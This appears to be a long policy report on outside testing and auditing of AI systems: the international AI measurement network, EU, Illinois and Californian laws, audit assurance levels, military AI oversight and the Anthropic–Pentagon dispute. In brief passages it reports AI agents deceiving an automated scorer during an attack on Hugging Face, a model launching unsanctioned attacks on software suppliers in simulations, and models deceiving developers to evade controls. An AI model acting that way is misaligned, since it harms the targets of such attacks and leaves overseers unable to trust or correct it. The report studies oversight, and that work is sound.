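Britain also works through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from the name to concentrate on the science of testing. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

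Members have run joint tests since the beginning. They needed no company's permission for the first, which used Meta's Llama 3.1, because anyone could download the model. In the 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks and translated data. Joint tests help show whether two laboratories get the same result from the same model. They also help with testing in different languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists languages among the points on which members agree.

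In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, check whether the questions were in a model's training data, and compare automatic grades with human judgement on a sample. This is sound advice, especially for a new group with little money.

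The guidance, though, covers only ready-made tests that a computer can mark, and mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how AI agents behave over long tasks, and tests of what a model tends to do without being asked. Those are the tests most likely to have given warning of the attack on Hugging Face. The network says it may address these areas later, and AISI promises more work on agents in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

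The network can't compel anyone to follow the guidance. It has no right to demand a model from a developer, and its members can't demand one another's results. The United States was a member the whole time the White House was asking companies to keep models from Britain.

### Weapons and test data

Military allies have stronger common interests, since a faulty system may shoot at their own soldiers. NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A year later the alliance created a Data and AI Review Board, with members from the allied countries, and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI.

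The board is a forum that helps allies apply the principles and share what they learn. It has no power to inspect a national weapon or keep it out of service. Each ally remains responsible for the systems it brings, so the quality of the check depends on that country's own testing. For American systems, it depends on a test office that has lost at least half its staff.

Buying a system doesn't guarantee an ally access to its test results. No general NATO rule entitles a buyer to the seller's data, and the United States decides case by case what military information to release to foreign governments. Britain was the largest foreign contributor to the development of the F-35 fighter, but the United States refused to give it the aircraft's software source code. An ally that negotiates well can get test reports as part of a sale, but outsiders usually can't find out whether it did.

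In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its military headquarters. In its announcement, the alliance praised the speed of the purchase, which took six months, but gave no accuracy figures. As a buyer, NATO is now an insider that can see how the system performs in its own exercises, but it also has a reason to defend the purchase.

Australia, Britain and the United States have tested AI together under their defence pact, AUKUS. In April 2023 they flew drones and drove ground vehicles at Upavon in southern England, using AI to detect and track military targets. They exchanged AI models between their systems and retrained models during flight. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could still carry out their missions under electronic attack.

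Testers had excellent access in these trials because the three countries had to understand one another's software to make it work together. But the people testing the systems were also building them, and their governments wanted the pact to succeed. The public announcements described what the machines had done but gave no rates of missed or false targets. The trials are better evidence that allies can share military AI than that they would criticise it.

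### Is a dependent ally free to judge?

Britain has no AI developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

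The events of September support both of them on access. The evidence on whether dependence also changes the institute's conclusions is more favourable to Britain. On 28 September, while its access was in doubt, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An institute anxious to please American companies would have published this at another time. The Zero Energy results were no more flattering to American models, though a company may not mind a finding that its model is powerful.

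Ministers were more careful. They did not criticise Anthropic in public and stressed how closely the government was working with Washington. Asked whether the October deal would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So far the pressure seems to affect what Britain says about the American government more than what its testers say about American models. That conclusion rests on what the institute has published, and readers could not tell if a report had been softened to protect a relationship.

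Like any outsider, Britain can test public products and open models, including the leading Chinese ones, without permission. But it depends on others for access to unreleased models and to those released only to selected organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was. In June the government said it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. That is little beside the tens of billions of dollars that leading developers spend, and it won't produce a rival soon. Until it does, the institute will be able to assess the most dangerous models only if their developers want its opinion and the American government doesn't object.

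## How is outside assessment of civilian AI being made a rule?

Britain's institute tests American models by invitation, and a developer can stop inviting it at any time. The European Union and three American states have begun to replace such arrangements with legal duties. Of these laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo regular outside audits, which start in 2028.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show some other way that it complies.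 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it was the first American law on frontier AI safety and is milder than a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws make large developers publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 follows this pattern and adds audits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

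There is no equivalent federal law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be assessed? | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Signatories, for their most advanced models | Nobody | Nobody |
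| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The government does the testing |
| What may the assessor see? | "All materials reasonably necessary" | The model, including its internals "as appropriate" | Whatever the developer allows | Models before release |
| Who reads the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, in summary | The government |
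| What follows from a bad one? | A fine if the developer broke its own framework | The developer must reduce the risk before it goes ahead | A fine if the developer broke its own framework | No published rule |

### Who must be assessed, and who chooses the assessor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only for companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model with investors' money is exempt from the audit, but it must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

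The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls and say whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company did what it had promised, and does not have to test any models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" assess each serious risk, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators test the model but don't audit the company. Developers could use the Code's two exceptions to avoid much of this duty.

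A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible for a minor update, but a model already on sale before the code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, as long as there is no reasonable ground to think it too dangerous. The code also lets developers disregard small increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. It seems a developer could use one exempt model as the reference for the next, so that several small increases add up to a large one that no outsider has examined.

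The other exception is for developers that look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under both exceptions, it must justify itself to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so an official can at least challenge a weak argument.

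The code requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. This leaves a third gap for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the research model behind most of that attack was never meant for sale.

Both systems let the developer choose its assessor. In Illinois, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law calls the auditor a third party, but by the usual test of who hires whom, it is a second party. A company can replace a strict auditor the following year, and that kind of pressure contributed to the false readings in Gujarat. The ban on financial interests may also be hard to interpret. A court might have to decide whether Anthropic's investment plans with Accenture rule out Accenture as its auditor.

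Signatories to the EU code have to explain their choice of evaluator. The code lists three qualifications for evaluators: expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how to define evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

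### What the assessor sees and who reads the result

Illinois auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the law requires a company to publish. The company can require auditors to read these versions on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. That protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

The EU code is more specific about models. Depending on the risk, evaluators should get access to a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after the code, had less than a week.

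The code also has rules for testing after release, which come close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and to versions with fewer safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They ordinarily can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. But developers write the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the rules do little for testers who haven't been selected.

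In Illinois, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general also gets a redacted version. The EU's AI Office receives more information, because signatories send it their own risk reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. They must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

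Rules on reporting AI accidents differ in their deadlines and in which accidents they cover. Illinois and New York require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Illinois counts an accident as a "critical safety incident" only if it hurts someone, causes catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or involves a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents' deception was aimed mostly at an automated scorer, so Illinois might not have required OpenAI to report it. The EU code probably would have, since signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

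### What follows from a bad result

In Illinois, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a company skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. A damning audit is not itself a violation, though it might supply evidence that the company broke its framework. Neither the audit nor a fine stops the company from releasing the model.

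EU signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict it, withdraw it or add safeguards. They judge this themselves, by criteria they have written. Behind the code stands the Commission, which can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion the maximum would be

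0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

or 500 times the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

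The American framework has the least settled consequences. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies will remember that when deciding whether to volunteer a model. The government can respond faster and more drastically than any state attorney general, but the framework's terms were still secret in early November. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the government tests for or what it does with a worrying result, and they had no published standard to hold it to.

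### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits with a much wider scope than any of these rules. Auditors would examine a company's computing hardware, how it makes decisions, and its models, including those it never releases. The audits would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would check the company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice, so a company couldn't pass just by keeping to a weak framework.

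The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it covers | Access | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best that outsiders had by January 2026, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The conclusion holds if the company's information is accurate and complete |
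| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information | Higher, because auditors rely less on the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper again | Higher, because auditors take fewer assumptions for granted |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to expose deliberate deception | Auditors can rule out any deception serious enough to matter |

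Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and want developers and governments to fund research to make them so.

The investigation at OpenAI shows why the differences matter. An auditor who had simply relied on the company's files would have missed the gaps in the first set of transcripts. Even the investigators' random check assumed that the message board was genuine, so a company trying to deceive them would have been harder to catch.

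Their proposal also deals with how quickly audits go out of date. Each conclusion would be listed with its assumptions and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture would be reviewed periodically, while new releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

To stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors". This body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could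 be paid or invited to do such audits. They therefore have an interest in how much auditing is done, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Licences, examiners and investigators

A government could also license several private verification bodies, let developers choose among them, and check the verifiers' work instead of every model. The state would then not have to hire many scarce specialists at private-sector salaries. But the bodies would compete for customers, and the easiest way to attract a developer is to be lenient. Certification didn't prevent leniency in Gujarat, and a licence would do little better unless somebody repeated a sample of the verifier's tests.

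Government examiners would not have to compete for customers, and they would have a legal right of entry, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The EU already has part of such a system, because the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are inadequate. American states are further from it. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will receive audit reports, but it would need a different kind of staff to examine a frontier developer. SB 315 already makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of running the law, so the state could pay assessors from the same source and choose them itself. Examiners would still be exposed to politics, as CAISI has been.

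A standing incident investigator, modelled on aviation accident boards, would have a smaller job. It would act only after something had gone wrong and could concentrate its experts on a few cases a year. It would need prompt notice, informative records and the right to demand them. The EU code helps by requiring signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. An Illinois incident report need contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. An investigator could open an inquiry with such a report but would need much more information to conduct it.

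An investigator can't replace an examiner because it starts work after the harm has happened, but it could help examiners improve by telling them what to look for.

### When do the developers want outsiders?

The Frontier Model Forum set out the developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which says that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". Outsiders can repeat a company's tests to confirm the results, apply their own methods, or supply skills that the company lacks. The forum considers outside assessments most valuable when a model is close to or past a threshold of dangerous ability, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check may be enough.

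The companies' own policies are also conditional. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising it "when available and feasible".

There is a good argument for this flexibility, since repeating a full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing power, and having the few competent assessors examine every minor update would keep them from the models that matter most. But developers usually use their own tests to judge whether a model is near a threshold, and if those tests underestimate the model, it will get less outside scrutiny when it needs more.

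SB 315 requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no minimum. A promise to use them "as appropriate" would be hard to break, so the company's auditor would have little to report. The forum's paper predates the companies' 2026 promises to admit embedded assessors, so some of the forum's members now accept more scrutiny than the paper recommends.

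### Too few auditors, and other objections

The most practical objection is that there are hardly any auditors. The forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That requirement was later dropped. Illinois allows much less time, roughly a year and a half from signature to the first audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

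A shortage of auditors is a better reason to phase audits in than to have none, because firms seldom train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. A deadline could also bring in consultants who know auditing but not AI. Illinois tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but a large consulting firm could meet that requirement by hiring a few.

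The lack of standards will be harder to fix with money. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed on what those are for frontier models. The forum acknowledges that assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. Until there are some, an auditor can say whether a company followed its own rules but not whether the rules were good enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects that under the Californian law a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Illinois auditors would face the same problem, although a company there must publish its reasons for a material change.

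Audits could also make the public feel safer than it is. Suppose that one developer in ten has a serious hidden weakness, and that an audit finds it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the weakness is there is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

so the report has reduced the risk only from 10% to about 7%. If the audit finds the weakness 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that "passed an independent audit" can mean very different things. A developer will print the same words on its website in either case, and the public may relax more than a weak audit justifies. Assurance levels would help if readers learned to ask for them. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

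Smaller companies fear the cost. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The American laws exempt companies below the revenue threshold, and the EU code lets small firms give less detail and ask the AI Office for help. Those exemptions answer most of the objection, but they make scrutiny depend on a company's revenue, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small developer with one very capable model could do as much harm as a large one, and Illinois would not require it to be audited.

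## How could outside scrutiny of military AI be organised?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and Illinois's auditors will examine developers, not the armed forces that buy from them, so military AI would need its own arrangements. Britain set up outside scrutiny for its military aircraft, and the United States did so for its nuclear weapons plants. Both arrangements have run long enough for others to learn from them.

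### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a danger designers had introduced decades earlier.

The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case, a written argument that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. AI developers now write similar risk reports. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case, and the ministry's project team hired the defence research company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry.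 QinetiQ approved the work anyway. Nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

In the terms used for AI audits, BAE made a first-party assessment and QinetiQ made a second-party one, which added almost nothing to BAE's. In 2008 an outsider, the coroner at the crew's inquest, said that the whole Nimrod fleet should stop flying. The ministry had already stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, but it declined to ground them, and the coroner could not force it to.

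Haddon-Cave wanted a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the rules for British military flying, certifies new types of aircraft, approves the companies that design and maintain them, and inspects units. It can withdraw an approval or restrict flying. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally accountable for the risk to life in the fleets they command.

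The authority has been willing to criticise its own ministry. After two Tornado jets collided off Scotland in 2012, killing three people, its published inquiry pointed to years of delay in fitting a collision warning system. Its parent body, the Defence Safety Authority, has also published inquiries into crashes of the Army's Watchkeeper drone, including some in which the drone's computer wrongly registered a touchdown. It is hard to say how many lives the authority's work has saved, because Britain now flies fewer military aircraft and has retired many of the old ones. The authority is a well-placed insider that answers to the defence secretary, and a minister who disliked it could cut it as Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office.

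### A board that can only recommend

The US Department of Energy makes and maintains America's nuclear warheads. Until the late 1980s it supervised the safety of its own plants almost alone, and several had serious contamination. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with up to five expert members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The members and their staff hold security clearances, and some staff work permanently at the plants. The board costs about $40 million a year.

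The board can investigate, demand documents, hold hearings and send the energy secretary formal recommendations, but it can't close a plant or fine anyone. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation within 45 days. The recommendation and the answer both appear in the government's official gazette unless they are classified. If the secretary accepts, the secretary must produce a plan for carrying out the recommendation. If the secretary rejects it and the board insists, Congress gets an explanation.

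Energy secretaries have accepted nearly all of the board's 60 or so recommendations, at least in part, but carrying them out has been harder. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium was sitting in unstable forms at plants that had stopped production. The department agreed to deal with it, then fell so far behind that the board issued a new recommendation on the subject in 2000. The board also misses some problems. In 2014 a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico, though the board oversaw both sites. The accident exposed about 20 workers to low levels of radiation and closed the store for nearly three years.

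The board has also had to defend its access. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited what the board could see and whom its staff could approach, much as OpenAI later limited Apollo's assessors. Congress responded in December 2019 by writing "prompt and unfettered access" into the law. Assessors of military AI could also turn to Congress, an option that AI companies' assessors lack.

### Six options for AI

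Neither institution could simply take on scrutiny of military AI. The Military Aviation Authority regulates aircraft, so software that ranks targets for a commander is outside its remit. The options below combine features of both institutions.

| Option | What it could find | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Restored test office | Faults before a weapon enters service | Staff, AI specialists and a legal duty that covers fast-track programmes |
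| Cleared academic reviewers | Poor test methods | Clearances and a right to publish |
| GAO audits with test data | Official claims that the data don't support | A central store of test results |
| Independent strike investigations | Causes of mistakes in combat | Preserved logs and a publication deadline |
| Published summaries of weapons reviews | Uses that the lawyers never considered | An order from the secretary, or a law |
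| Review by allies | Faults that endanger their own troops | Contract rights to test results |

**The test office** is the quickest place to start, because it already exists and the law lets it delay a major weapon. Congress has begun to protect it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the office's budget to also cover contracts with outside research centres, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren. The members say the department is not meeting the act's requirements.

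More money alone would not be enough. In June GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough say over staffing. The reorganisation removed the senior civilians who had given the office more equal standing with the generals, and restricted the staff's access to secure rooms, which makes classified work harder. The director was trying to fill the gap with lower-grade supervisors, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

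A determined director matters too. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the nominee to run the office would not promise to honour Congress's requests to examine particular weapons. It also found that the list of programmes whose operational tests the office oversees had shrunk from 251 to 152. (GAO's figures are higher, probably because it counted other kinds of testing.) The Army's new rifle is no longer on the list. It is the first wholly new standard rifle since the M16, whose failures in Vietnam helped lead to the office's creation.

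**Cleared academics** have advised the Pentagon for more than 60 years through JASON, a group of scientists who study classified problems in the summer. But the department chooses the questions, and in 2019 it ended the group's main contract, so JASON is more like a hired adviser than an independent reviewer. The reserve of outside experts requested in the president's June memorandum would also lack independence unless its rules gave members the right to choose topics and publish. Getting a clearance alone takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks. Congress could avoid these weaknesses by copying the nuclear board, giving members fixed terms and a legal right to records, and requiring the secretary to respond publicly by a deadline.

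**GAO** has the independence but has mostly relied on what officials tell it about their AI. With test data it could check for itself, and a useful check need not be large. The last public figures for Maven put its accuracy at 60%, against 84% for human analysts. If auditors drew 100 objects at random from recent imagery and Maven again got 60 right, the standard error would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049

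so the true figure would lie between about 50% and 70%, and the auditors could say with confidence that Maven still trailed the analysts' old score. They would have to know what each object really was, which is the expensive part, and the images would have to come from the places where the military is using Maven.

Getting the data is harder than analysing it. A contractor now manages the department's test results, and GAO has asked whether the department should build its own store of them. Supplier contracts often don't give the department the right to use data from its own operations. According to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress, which could make suppliers slower to answer them.

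**Strike investigations** could be modelled on how the US Air Force investigates its own crashes, which is a good example. One board takes confidential testimony to prevent future accidents, and a separate board writes a public report. No such arrangement covers strikes on civilians, and in Minab the command that carried out the strike also ran the inquiry.

A Dutch case shows that a more independent inquiry is possible, but also that it can be slow and lack evidence. In 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission published its findings in January 2025, almost ten years later. Within weeks, the defence ministry found video that it had believed lost. Investigators of AI-assisted strikes would need the software's logs, so someone outside the chain of command should hold a copy from the first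 day.

Militaries could publish summaries of their **weapons reviews** without much difficulty. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, the US Army's legal journal, printed the full review of a new combat shotgun. For an AI weapon, a one-page summary could state what kinds of target and terrain the lawyers assumed, what testing they relied on, and which software changes would require a new review. Journalists and human rights groups could then compare the assumptions with what happened in a war. The summary wouldn't show whether the legal reasoning was sound, and lawyers who expect publication may write more cautiously.

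**Allies** can get clearances most easily, but they see only what the seller agrees to show. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, worth about $300 million. Its defence minister said Poland would keep the servers and data and hold "all the keys". The newsletter points out that holding the servers doesn't settle who may examine the code and the models. If buyers made test results and audit rights a condition of purchase, several could pool their findings, though each would also have an interest in defending its decision to buy.

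### What Congress has done so far

Besides protecting the test office, the fiscal 2026 act required the department to form a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The department must also notify Congress when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The team consists of insiders, but Congress will at least learn from the notices how often the department waives a review that its own rule requires.

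The House passed its defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme to identify, track and fix AI faults and incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This could be the most useful provision for outsiders, even though the department would run the programme, because it would create the records that GAO or an investigator needs. The bill would also set up a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee's version would let the department create a command for autonomous systems and would direct it to build a shared system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

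In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. But apart from the proposed requirement to hand over the Minab report, little in either bill would let an outsider examine an AI system.

### Can the supplier act as a check?

A company that sells a model to an army is an insider, since it built the system and earns money from it. But it knows the model's weaknesses better than the army does, and it can refuse to sell. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the use of Claude, and its dispute with the Pentagon shows how much such a refusal can achieve.

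American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the department switch suppliers.

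The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a limit, and he feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of something essential creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a strong argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

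Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. It refused. The same day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from dealing with it. The Pentagon had six months to switch, so Central Command was still using Claude to rank targets in Iran the next day.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, noting that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law, which does not require a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV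 Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The judges also gave the same evidence different weight. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and on a report that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The California court had found that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass.

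On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The Defense Department had already approved eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks in May, up from one, and by September it was about to finish moving classified work off Claude (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

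Even before the break, Anthropic was a weak check on the military. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's limits existed only on paper. The company could not read the military's prompts, so it would not have known if an officer had broken the terms, and it could not change a model after delivery or shut it down. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unless OpenAI can see more of what its customer does than Anthropic could, it has to trust the department to comply.

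The September ruling may also affect how suppliers build their models. The court held that training Claude to decline certain tasks counted as manipulating its design, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a cautious supplier now has a legal reason to train its models to refuse less. The president gave suppliers another reason in his June memorandum, which told the department to end contracts with companies that limit its use of their technology.

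Suppliers would be more useful providing evidence about their models than deciding which military uses to allow. A contract could require a developer to give the test office and GAO its full test results and a list of the tasks at which its model is unreliable. Amodei's emails contained a warning of this kind, but no independent office was responsible for checking whether it was right.

### Secrecy and speed

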